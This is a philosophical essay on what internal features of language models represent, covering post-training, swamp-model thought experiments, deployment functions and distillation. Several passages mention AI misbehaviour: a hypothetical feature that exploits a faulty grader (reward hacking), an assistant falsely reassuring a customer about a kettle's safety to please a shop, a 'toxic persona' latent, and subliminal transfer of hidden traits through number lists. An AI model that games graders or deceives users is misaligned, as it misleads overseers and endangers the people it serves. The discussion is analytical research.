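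The fourth situation is less clear. Group-based reinforcement learning only compares attempts with one another, so if all eight attempts succeed, each gets zero credit and no weights change. Training therefore doesn't update a feature that makes the model succeed every time, just as it doesn't update a feature that the task never uses. Training would repair the feature if it failed, but it hasn't failed, so there has been no selection. The lack of selection may not matter on Schwartz's view that a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful, but it does matter on Garson's definition, because no competing variant did worse.

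The better a pretrained feature already serves the new task, the less post-training may select for it. This is a problem for the claim that accurate states persist through tuning because they carry useful information. There could be less reason to assign a new function to a truth feature that was reliable from the start than to one that tuning had to correct repeatedly. Researchers could check whether training maintained a feature or merely left it alone by recording the gradients from individual examples during post-training.

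### Does a penalty for change preserve the old function?

Preference tuning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention this penalty as a way to balance preferences against fluency. It could also matter for functions, because it penalizes changes that alter the model's outputs even when they don't affect the reward.

In the invented network, let z be the log-odds of "Wait" after an error, and let z₀ be their value in the starting model. Let Δr be how much more reward the model expects if it writes "Wait" than if it carries on. With a penalty of α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the average push on z is

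p(1 − p) [Δr − α(z − z₀)]

The push on z, the log-odds of going back, is zero when z = z₀ + Δr/α. After an error, the pretrained network has z₀ = −0.9. If α is 0.1 and going back raises the expected reward by Δr = 0.29, z rises by 2.9 to 2.0, which corresponds to the rerouted network's probability of 0.88. If going back doesn't change the expected reward, the best value of z is z₀, and the penalty reverses any drift away from it.

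The penalty can therefore actively maintain old features, but only through their effects on the output. It has no effect at the start of training, when z equals z₀.

The penalty selects for agreement with the starting model. If that model confidently repeats a false claim, the penalty preserves that error along with everything else. Pretraining kept a feature because it helped match human text, whereas the penalty keeps it because it helps match the starting model's predictions. The effects are similar where the starting model predicts text well but differ where it is wrong. The starting model has often had some post-training already, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, so the penalty also preserves what instruction tuning changed.

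On Millikan's original definition, the feature keeps its old function with or without the penalty, because that function still helps explain why the feature exists. The penalty matters more on a modern-history account, where it gives the feature a recent history of being maintained, but for a slightly different effect from the one pretraining selected. Calling this selection for the old function would overstate the case.

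One could measure the penalty's contribution by damaging the same feature in two copies of a model, then training both on the reward but only one with the penalty. If the feature recovers only in the copy trained with the penalty, the penalty is maintaining it and the reward is not. Similar outputs alone aren't evidence that the penalty maintains a feature, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stayed close to the starting model even without an explicit penalty.

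### Do functions add up or replace one another?

Before asking whether a later stage changed a feature's function, researchers need to know whether the information was already there. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tests this for semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. Linear probes found some role information in the pretrained networks, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 10 to 26%, so some of the information came from pretraining. Fine-tuning the models to identify roles then reorganised the deeper layers so much that their similarity to the pretrained ones fell to between 0.25 and 0.49, on a scale where 1 means identical. Because the probe scores were low, fine-tuning may have added more information, and probes can't show what the information was selected for at either stage.

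Suppose that a feature passes this check and has both an old connection, which helps to predict other people's corrections, and a new one to "Wait". Researchers could damage each connection in a separate copy of the model and continue the post-training. On a modern-history account, the results would mean the following:

| Old connection recovers | New connection recovers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
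| Yes | Yes | The feature has both functions |
| No | Yes | The new function is replacing the old one |
| Yes | No | The feature keeps its old function, and the new effect is a by-product |
| No | No | Post-training maintains neither function |

The continued run has to be long enough, at its learning rate, for a useful connection to recover. The result also depends on the data mixture. Including ordinary web text in post-training continues to reinforce the old connection, so a feature may end up with two functions, where training on math alone would leave it with one. In Olmo 3, instruction data and reasoning traces were added during midtraining, so both kinds of data may have been shaping its features at once before post-training began.

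Millikan's original theory doesn't require the old connection to recover. A feature's functions accumulate, so one activation can be correct for one consumer and mistaken for another. In 30 of the 100 activations counted above, there was an error that didn't affect the answer. Each of those activations would be correct as a sign of an error but mistaken as a sign that going back would prevent a wrong answer. These assessments are compatible if content belongs to a feature together with a particular use, but then whether an activation is correct depends on the use.

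Content could also be indeterminate because training never separated the alternatives. A version of Williams's test can show when this happens. Suppose researchers edit the feature to respond to all 90 errors in one copy of the model, and only to the 60 that matter in another. If the model goes back whenever the feature responds and always fixes the answer, both copies correct 60 answers. When the reward depends only on the final answer, they score the same, so their success gives no reason to prefer one content to the other.

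Suppose the developers subtract 0.1 from the reward each time the model goes back, to discourage long answers. The copy that responds to every error scores 60 − 9 = 51, while the copy that responds only to errors that matter scores 60 − 6 = 54, so success now supports the narrower content. Papineau's theory would support it even without the penalty, because all the benefits of going back came from the 60 errors that mattered. A vervet's call likewise means "eagle" even though false alarms do little harm. Neander's theory would still support "there is an error in this step" until training changed what the feature responds to. The penalty pushes training towards that change, so a reward that at first alters only the standard of success may eventually change the feature as well.

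## Does training history decide content at all?

Most verdicts on the "Wait" feature depend on facts about training that nobody could learn from the finished weights. But the weights and the input determine the probability of every next token, so one can reasonably doubt that a feature's content depends on anything else.

### Identical weights, different pasts

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and forming, by chance, an exact duplicate of a living man. The duplicate has no past, so a theory that ties content to selection implies that nothing in its head is about anything yet. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the same result for language models. In their thought experiment Swamp LLM, a model M₁ goes through ordinary pretraining and post-training. A second model, M₂, was never trained, but its random starting weights happen to equal M₁'s final ones, so the two models give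 identical probabilities for every prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière still hold that only M₁'s states can be about the world.

They give two reasons. First, when M₂ first exists, nothing in the world has affected its weights, even through text, so its states carry no information about the world. Second, no selection has given those states a function, so there is no principled way to count some of its outputs as successes and others as failures. If M₂ names Warsaw as the capital of Poland, readers supply the meaning, as they would for words that ants accidentally traced in sand.

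The lack of information affects some features more than others. M₂'s weights match the facts about Poland only by luck. But an error feature in M₂ would lack only a function, because it would have an ordinary causal connection to real errors, responding as soon as somebody typed one in.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief fine-tuning would start to supply functions. Oddly, the features that work best could be the last to gain one, because M₂ already performs as well as a fully trained model. In group-based reinforcement learning, questions that a model always gets right don't change its weights.

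In Coelho Mollo and Millière's other case, Lucky Pre-Training, M₂ goes through pretraining only but happens to end up with the weights that M₁ reached after post-training. They conclude that M₂'s states have whatever content pretraining can give them, which they think is some content in limited domains, but that the states that get their content from preference tuning in M₁ lack that content in M₂.

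This coincidence is easy to arrange for the invented network. If web text followed 88% of errors with "Wait", pretraining alone would bring the readout weight w to 3, the value that reinforcement learning reached in the rerouted network, and the two networks would have the same weights. Suppose that the same miscopied number, which doesn't affect the answer, then activates the error feature equally in both networks, and both go back to correct it. On Papineau's theory, the feature is mistaken in the network that reinforcement learning trained, because going back prevented no wrong answer. In the other network, the feature may simply mean that a correction is coming, in which case it is right, because one came.

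Accepting this limits what content can explain. If M₁'s states have content and M₂'s don't, content can't be what makes M₁ write one word rather than another, since M₂ writes the same word without it. Defenders can answer that content explains why M₁ has states with these effects and why it succeeds so often, since M₁'s success comes from its training while M₂'s is a fluke. That is a legitimate but smaller role for content than many interpretability researchers have in mind. It also means that someone who has a model's weights but no record of its training can't determine the content of its states. A safety team would have no practical reason to treat M₁ and M₂ differently, because every test or repair that works on one works on the other.

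Papineau has long replied to the swamp case by comparing teleosemantics to the claim that water is H₂O. He argues that teleosemantics is a theory of actual representations, so imaginary ones can't refute it. This reply is weaker for neural networks, because people do make networks without training them. For example, Jain and colleagues used Tracr to compile networks with a counting feature that no training selected. A selected-effects theorist can plausibly say that the feature gets its function from the programmer's design, but then people's purposes can give a component its function without any training.

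### Functions from use

The main rival to the historical view holds that the functions relevant to content come partly from the intentions of designers, deployers and users. Iwan Williams argues for this in the abstract of his talk *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, listed in the programme for a conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP, 2026). An etiological function is one that derives from a thing's history, as selected-effects functions do, and metasemantics is the study of what gives things their meaning. In an earlier paper on structural correspondences, Williams had instead tied a model's task to whatever had stabilised its dispositions.

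Williams calls these deployment functions. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A component of the system has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. On this account, the error feature in a model that people use to solve problems could have the function of registering errors, because registering them helps the model solve problems.

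Williams's abstract presents an opposing argument from Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). Engineers don't write the inner workings of a neural network by hand, and they usually have no beliefs about what a particular component does. Hurshman concludes that the components of opaque networks have no functions that derive from anyone's intentions, since engineers can hardly intend a mechanism to do something if they don't know it exists.

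Williams answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because it contains minerals that form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans had no concept of such structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming the plates because doing so served that purpose. The intention applies to the whole, and the parts get their functions by helping to fulfil that intention.

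The example shows that a component can have a function even if its makers had no beliefs about it, but it doesn't clearly favour use over history as the basis of that function. If Roman builders kept a recipe because earlier harbours had lasted, the plates help explain why the recipe survived, and a selected-effects theorist would assign them the same function. The first sea wall built from the mixture is a better test. On Williams's account, its minerals had their function at once. A selected-effects theorist would have to say that they gained it only once the recipe spread, or that it came from the builders' intentions.

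### Three requirements

Williams sets three requirements for an account of functions in AI. The first is that it must be normative, so that a component can fail to do what it ought to do. The second is that it must allow misrepresentation, which on this account happens when a component fails to carry information it should carry about some condition. Williams grants that historical functions meet both requirements.

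Williams thinks deployment functions do better on the remaining requirement, explanatory relevance. Interpretability researchers describe what a model represents to predict its failures, reduce bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. They usually want to know how a component contributes to the task people now use the model for, which may differ from the task that shaped it in training.

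Training history remains useful for those purposes, since knowing which false beliefs a model's raters shared helps predict where its answers will be wrong. Williams can accept this without giving up the account, because the cause of an error need not determine the content of the mistaken state.

Behaviour that nobody wants is a harder problem. OpenAI's researchers found a "toxic persona" latent that produced malicious answers. Nobody deploys an assistant to be malicious, so causing these answers serves no deployment function and can't give the latent any content. Williams could reply that the latent gets its content from uses such as writing a villain's lines for a novelist, and keeps that content when it misfires on a question about money. This reply works only if the latent has some wanted use. Suppose reinforcement learning strengthened a feature that detects when a faulty grader will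 accept a wrong answer. No designer, deployer or user wants the model to exploit the fault, but a researcher would still want to say what the feature represents. A selected-effects theorist can do so, because detecting the fault earned the reward.

The two sides may also want different things from a theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states have meaning that doesn't depend on outside interpreters. A deployment function doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a particular output, but it does depend on what people want from the system. Someone looking for meaning that belongs to the model itself might see Williams's proposal as giving up the search. Cojocariu, who rejects the historical account for language models, thinks grounding is something achieved by organisms that encounter the world and care about what happens in it. On this view, new uses for a model would not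 supply grounding.

### Changing a function without training

If use determines function, a new use can change a feature's function while every weight stays the same. Suppose a publisher uses the rerouted network to check textbooks, where every error matters. A tutoring company later uses the same network to solve problems. It pays for each token and cares only about the final answer, so going back over a harmless error wastes money. If the feature's content follows its use, 90 of the 100 activations counted earlier are correct for the publisher but only 60 are correct for the tutoring company, because the other 30 marked errors that would not have spoiled the answer.

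Changing the prompt is often enough to put a model to a new use. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes how developers turn a text predictor into a question-answering system by placing a sample conversation before the user's question. Other prompts make the same model summarise news, write screenplays, translate or solve logic puzzles, all without further training. Shanahan argues that in each application the model only generates statistically likely continuations, and that this is still true after fine-tuning with human feedback. For example, a user who asks where Frodo lives may want a fact about a novel or an address in England, and whether "the Shire" is a good answer depends on which. On Shanahan's view, only the user makes this distinction, and the model generates a likely continuation either way.

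Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a middle position. They call next-token prediction the model's proximate function but allow that it can serve further, "ultimate" functions that concern the world, and they think a prompt may set such a function. They cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave models a few examples that paired colour words with their numerical red, green and blue values, and asked for more. Success depends on what the colours are like. Some researchers think that transformers handle such prompts by running something like a learning process in a single pass through the network. If so, the examples would select among activation patterns without changing any weights, and the historical view could also allow a function to change after training. This differs from the textbook case, in which the publisher and the tutoring company could send the network exactly the same text,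 because the examples are part of the input and change the activations.

Deployment functions therefore still allow identical networks to differ in content, which was the awkward result of the swamp case. On Williams's account, M₁ and M₂ have the same functions if people use them the same way, but two copies of M₁ can have different functions if people use them differently. The difference in content then comes from the networks' present surroundings rather than their past.

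### Whose purpose counts?

A single deployment can involve conflicting purposes. Suppose a developer designs an assistant to give true answers, a shop deploys it to keep customers happy, and a customer uses it to find out whether a kettle is safe. One of its features tracks whether the customer will like an answer. When this feature leads the assistant to falsely reassure the customer that the kettle is safe, it serves the shop's purpose and defeats the other two. Williams's definition joins design, deployment and use with "or", so the assistant has all three functions, and the feature has both worked and failed.

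Millikan's theory allows a feature's content to be relative to a use, but this would be of little help to a researcher who wants to label the feature. A popular model serves millions of people at a time, and the feature would have a separate content for each purpose.

The alternative is to rank the purposes. Philosophers who study ordinary artefacts disagree about how to do this. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) reports that some let the designer's intentions settle an artefact's function, while others look to users' practices and goals. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, makes function depend on both intention and reproduction. Such a theory might discount one customer's odd use of an assistant if that use played no part in why anyone made more copies, but function would then depend on history again. Williams also takes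 part in P1's Danish research programme *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, whose description treats the role of user and designer intentions as an open question.

### Functions without history or purpose

Robert Cummins proposed a sparser account in 1975. A part's causal-role function is whatever it contributes to a capacity of the larger system that a researcher wants to explain. The heart has the function of pumping because pumping helps explain how blood circulates. The same would be true of the heart of Davidson's swamp creature.

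Circuit studies of neural networks already describe components by their causal roles. Prakash and colleagues, for example, sorted 72 attention heads into groups that find, carry and use the position of a box. Steering and activation swapping measure such roles fairly directly.

The account has trouble explaining malfunction. In the invented network that training has both rewritten and rerouted, the old error feature now responds to long steps and triggers "Wait". Its causal role is to make the network go back after long steps, and it does this perfectly. Calling it a broken error detector requires a standard that its present behaviour doesn't supply. For hearts, the standard could be what is typical, since most hearts pump. But every copy of a released model has the same weights, so they all share any defect, which makes the defect typical. A feature's typical response across inputs can't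 be the standard either, because most of the alarms a detector raises can be false.

Williams offers deployment functions as a remedy. People want the network to reach right answers, so a component malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution to this. That works for an error detector that usually responds to errors but misses one. It is less clear that it works for a feature that never responds to errors. By definition, a component has a function only if it contributes to the system's purpose, and this one doesn't. To say that detecting errors is still its characteristic contribution, we would have to cite what it did before training rewrote it, which is a fact about its history. A selected-effects theorist can say that a heart that has never pumped still has the function of pumping, because the hearts of its owner's ancestors pumped.

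The three accounts assign functions to a model's features as follows:

| Case | Selected effects | Deployment | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamp LLM that nobody has used | None | None | As in the trained model |
| Swamp LLM that people use to answer questions | None until training selects some | As in a trained model with the same use | As in the trained model |
| Lucky Pre-Training, same use as its twin | Only those that pretraining selected | As in its twin | As in its twin |
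| Trained model that moves from checking to solving | Unchanged | Can change | Unchanged, unless the researcher asks about a different capacity |

### An experiment on training history

Real networks with different training histories rarely end up identical. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether a long period of shared training would remove the differences. The experiment used 20 pairs of small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0–4 first and the other learned 5–9 first. After learning both sets, they trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

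Mutlu counted a pair as matched when both networks reached 97% accuracy and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard within 10,000 updates. Mutlu compared their internals using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. The history score is 1 minus the average CKA at two layers, so 0 means perfect agreement. It averaged 0.139 across the matched pairs. The two networks in a matched pair still gave different answers on about 3% of images. Because their accuracy was above 98%, this suggests that they mostly made different mistakes.

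More shared training didn't remove the difference. In a separate run with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000, though five pairs are too few to show a real increase. The effect also didn't depend on learning different digits first. When both early phases used all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, five matched pairs had an average score of 0.162.

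Part of the cause may be that some units stop learning. The networks used ReLU, which has zero slope for negative inputs, so a unit that is inactive on an example gets no gradient from it. Replacing ReLU with a variant that has a small slope for negative inputs lowered the score after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115, with a drop in all five pairs.

These are tiny networks, and Mutlu doesn't claim that the same thing must happen in large models. Mutlu also reports no baseline for pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the images in a different sequence, so it is hard to tell how much of the score comes from task order and how much from any small difference in early training. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that a long final stage erases what earlier stages did.

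Comparing the paired networks can't show that history fixes content, because their weights differ. Someone who thinks content depends only on a network's present structure could attribute any other difference between the networks to their weights. Swamp LLM separates the theories only because its weights are identical to the trained model's, which also means that every experiment on the two networks would give the same result.

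Networks with different internals can also have the same content. The online essay *What the hell is a representation anyway* applies to AI the distinction between a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, and its content. For example, two maps can show the same coastline in different projections. Mutlu's networks may likewise differ in vehicle but share the same content. When Mutlu froze them and trained a new linear readout on each with 500 examples of every digit, their average accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points. With 50 examples the gap was 0.58 points, so the information was present in both networks but somewhat easier to extract from one.

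Even a historical theory could give the paired networks the same contents. Both were trained for up to 50,000 updates under the same pressure to recognise ten digits. On a modern-history account, a feature in each network could have the function of indicating a seven, even though the two features developed in a different order and lie along different directions.

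## What do the features of a distilled model represent?

DeepSeek's R1 may backtrack after an error because backtracking earned it rewards, while a smaller model trained on R1's text may backtrack only because R1 did. The raters or answer checkers that shaped the teacher may play no direct part in distilling the student. If what a feature represents depends on how it was selected, as some theories hold, a feature in the student could represent something different from its counterpart in the teacher, even if both respond to the same inputs and have the same effects.

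### What the student's updates respond to

In the classic method, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, softened both models' probabilities with a temperature T, which divides each logit z before the usual conversion:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's softened probabilities p and the student's, q. Multiplying it by T² keeps the gradients at roughly the same size when T changes:

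loss = T² Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Suppose that after a faulty step the teacher's logits are 4 for "Wait", 2 for "But" and 0 for "So", while the student's are 4, 0 and 2:

| | "Wait" | "But" | "So" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.203 |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | |
| Student, T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.619 |

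The models give "Wait" the same probability, so the loss comes entirely from the less likely tokens, which count for more at the higher temperature. Gradient descent changes each of the student's logits in proportion to p_i − q_i, raising "But" and lowering "So". The update would be the same if the step had been sound. Correctness affects the update directly only if the developers add a loss term for the correct label, as Hinton and colleagues recommend when labels are available.

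Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits they used to train a student model. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the small probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits.

Most distilled reasoning models, including DeepSeek's, learn from text that the teacher wrote. At each position, the student is trained on one sampled token instead of the teacher's probabilities. Averaged over many samples at T = 1, the push on each logit is still p_i − q_i, the teacher's probability minus the student's, so the training signal is the same on average but noisier.

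In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token, so the student gets little training on habits it never shows. In *ErrOPD* (2026), students that already made the teacher's error in at least 0.11% of samples reached at least half the teacher's error rate within 42 steps, while a student that began without the error did not acquire it. The exception was a student that often ran past the end of a list. It learned the teacher's habit of closing lists too early, because correcting the overrun also taught it to do that.

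With any of these methods, the student can start from the teacher's own base model or from an unrelated one. The loss is the same either way, but the starting point changes which internal adjustments reduce it, and this affects what the student learns.

### Reasoning features in distilled models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared three of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) with their base models. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on the middle layer, using 200 million tokens of R1's reasoning and 200 million of general text. The base and distilled models shared most features. The features most specific to the distilled models included some for self-reflection, often active around "Wait", and some for checking a result. The 14B model seemed to have more distinctive features than the smaller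 ones.

Steering with one such feature made a distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?". Steering with another, linked to drawing conclusions, made it answer more directly. Similar features in the base model had no such effect, and Baek and Tegmark suspect that they respond only to the word "wait". But a feature may still track errors even if steering with it doesn't produce the expected behaviour, as in Ward and colleagues' backtracking experiment, where training seems to have changed the readout.

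Baek and Tegmark also removed features that were active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". This made the words less likely in the distilled models and changed little in the base models. The difference is partly due to how they chose the features, since they removed only those whose direction was longer in the distilled model. Their crosscoders also used the L1 penalty that makes some shared features look exclusive to one model. They compared each student with its own base model, so the experiment can't show whether R1 has the same features.

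Other evidence conflicts on how many of these mechanisms are new. Venhoff and colleagues attribute some new mechanisms to distillation, but it seems to add fewer to larger models, whose base models already have more of them. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) identified neurons that help Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct reason, then amplified the same neurons in DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. This also improved the distilled model's reasoning, so it still uses some inherited mechanisms as well as any new ones.

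A student model can also pick up its teacher's style without the benefits. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on correct solutions to mathematics problems from teachers ranging from long-winded reasoning models to models that answer briefly. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each matrix. Students of the reasoning models picked up their hesitations and long monologues. Removing a shared set of directions from the correction reduced words like "wait" to between 0.2% and 10% of their former frequency, but removing random directions of equal size often worked nearly as well.

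Across all the teachers, the students scored below their untrained versions in 41 of 54 comparisons. For students of the reasoning teachers, part of the loss came from solutions that hit the length limit. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes a more direct harm. Students reached a correct intermediate answer, wrote something like "Wait, let me verify", and switched to a wrong one. Imitating the teacher had reinforced backtracking whether or not it helped the student.

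### Does the student reproduce the teacher's circuits?

A student model that matches its teacher's outputs may still use different mechanisms, and students often don't match the outputs. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found large differences between teachers' and students' predictions on images, even when the student had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly.

The closest comparisons of circuits use GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, a student with six layers instead of twelve. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied how both models continue a series of numbers. In GPT-2, head 1 of layer 9 attends from the end of the text to the last number and helps to produce the next one. Head 1 of layer 4 does this in DistilGPT-2. Disabling the head reduced the correct answer's lead over a wrong one by 35% in GPT-2 and by 78% in the student, because the student has fewer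 other components that can do the same job. The student had also merged the work of two GPT-2 layers into one, and it had no counterpart to another layer that wrongly pushed GPT-2 towards repeating the last number.

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) tested two other tasks. On sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose a later year, DistilGPT-2 kept most of GPT-2's ability. Head 1 of layer 4 in DistilGPT-2 again performed the same function as head 1 of layer 9 in GPT-2. The other task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing.

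The surviving head, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe as a mechanism that distillation moved into an earlier layer, may simply have been in the student from the start. DistilGPT-2's developers initialized it by copying every other layer of GPT-2. Haskins and Adams matched three pairs of heads between the models, and in each pair the head has the same number within its layer (4, 11 and 1). With twelve heads per layer, the probability of all three numbers matching by chance is 1 in 1,728. These heads are probably copies of GPT-2's weights that training preserved, rather than mechanisms that the student rebuilt from outputs.

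Similarity scores can also hide failures. Haskins and Adams devised a measure of how closely a student's important components match its teacher's, and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.92 out of 1 against GPT-2 on the name task. Yet their figures imply that DistilGPT-2 favoured the wrong name, with an average logit difference of about −0.5, compared with 3.2 for GPT-2. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) added a loss term that aligns the student's components with the teacher's, and its students outperformed those trained on outputs alone.

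### Preferences hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In the standard experiment, the researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student, a copy of the same original model, on the remaining replies without the prompt about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal.

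Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10,000 number lists per animal. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. This rose to 50.4% after training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher with the most effective size of LoRA correction. Lists from a dolphin-loving teacher had no effect at any size, and the effect vanished when they trained all the weights.

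The student's preference for wolves also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers when the test prompt also called it ChatGPT, but in only 0.9% when the test prompt called it Qwen. The preference was evidently tied to words the student saw throughout training.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why a shared start helps. Let the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and let the teacher's training move them by a small amount δ. Let J hold the rates at which the outputs that the student will copy change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

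δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step can't go against δ, the teacher's update. If δ was a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for cats, then a small enough step by the student towards copying any of the teacher's outputs can't, to first order, reduce the student's own preference for cats.

For example, take a network with two weights, both starting at 0. Its "cat" logit is θ₁ + θ₂ and its logit for some number is 2θ₁ − θ₂. A training step towards "cat" moves the teacher to (0.1, 0.1), which raises the "cat" logit by 0.2 and the number's logit by 0.1. A student with the same start that learns to match only the number's logit moves to (0.04, −0.02), which also raises its "cat" logit by 0.02. In a student with a different start, the number's logit might be θ₁ − 2θ₂. Matching the same rise would move that student to (0.02, −0.04) and lower its "cat" logit by 0.02.

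*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first update, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested the later updates in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights but saw only random noise, and learned to copy three extra outputs that stood for no digit. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly. The cosine between each training step and the step that would have improved digit recognition averaged only 0.0075, but was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each step, accuracy fell to chance (10%), while the student copied the three outputs as well as before.

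A shared start is not strictly necessary in language models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the teacher's and student's initial weights and the order of their pretraining data. They counted the runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Pythia teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
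|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some of the signal was simpler than the theorem suggests. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies as the teacher's, Pythia students kept 40–92% of the effect, though OLMo students kept only 5–36%. The effect also appeared when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it doesn't depend on LoRA.

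Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's prompt shifted its activations roughly along one direction, and that fine-tuning gave the student a closely aligned shift. Resetting the student's activations along that direction removed more than half of the preference. When they steered teachers with random directions that had no recognisable meaning, students learned those too. A teacher can therefore pass on an internal direction as well as the behaviour that goes with it.

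### Can a student inherit a function?

One view is that the student's features have the teacher's functions because they are copies. Millikan's 1984 theory sets conditions for copying, which she calls reproduction. B reproduces A in some respect if they share a property because of laws operating in that situation, and if, under those laws, B's property would have differed correspondingly had A's been different. The causation must run from A to B. A photocopy reproduces the letters on a page but not the thickness of the page, which depends on the paper loaded in the copier.

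Much of a student's behaviour meets these conditions. For example, if the teacher wrote "Wait" after 60% of errors instead of 88%, the student would tend towards 60%. The heads that DistilGPT-2 seems to have inherited as weights also meet them. So does the direction in Blank's experiments, because steering the teacher differently gave the student a different direction.

The case is weaker for an error feature in a model trained on R1's text. Suppose errors in the text nearly always occur in long steps. A student could match R1 by detecting length, and R1's detector could change in many ways without changing the text. The student would then have copied R1's behaviour without copying the feature. Millikan also allows things that don't copy each other directly to belong to one family. Hearts do, because copied genes have the function of building them. But a solution to a mathematics problem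 doesn't have the function of building an error detector, unless the developers' reasons for collecting it give it that function.

Where copying does occur, it can pass on a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Millikan's theory allows functions to come from the selection of memes (copied pieces of culture) as well as genes. Going back after errors became common in R1 because it led to right answers, and the student does it because R1 did. Those right answers help explain the student's habit, so on Millikan's original theory, preventing wrong answers can be the habit's function. But copying can't pass on a function that the teacher's trait never had. For example, a preference for cats that came from a prompt was not selected in the teacher for its effects.

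A modern-history theorist would look at the student's own training, where a feature persisted if it helped to match the teacher. On this view, the error feature's function is to help predict what R1 would write. It may still represent errors, because tracking errors can be an efficient way to predict someone who corrects them, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argued about pretraining. The student's cat direction is a stranger case, because training selected it for its effect on numbers, and liking cats was a by-product. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model along its own trait directions made it better at predicting numbers from a teacher with the same trait.

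On the remaining view, the student's features get their functions from the purpose of the distillation. DeepSeek presumably wanted smaller models that solve problems, so an error feature that helps solve them has that function even if training never involved checking an answer. It is hard to say which purpose counts, because the developers also wanted the training run to make the student match the teacher. If that immediate aim sets the function, this view gives the same result as the previous one.

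### When the student copies a mistake

The views differ on cases where the teacher is wrong. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the perimeter of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 2. The model multiplies the sides and answers 6 instead of 10. Suppose the teacher has a feature that normally responds to questions about area and causes the teacher to multiply, but wrongly activates on the word "perimeter". The student copies the feature, including this error, and also answers 6.

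The answer is false on any view, because "perimeter" has a public meaning. What the views disagree about is whether the state inside the student is mistaken:

| Where the student's function comes from | Student multiplies, like the teacher | Student adds up the sides and gets 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher, by copying | Mistaken | Correct |
| Matching the teacher | Correct | Mistaken |
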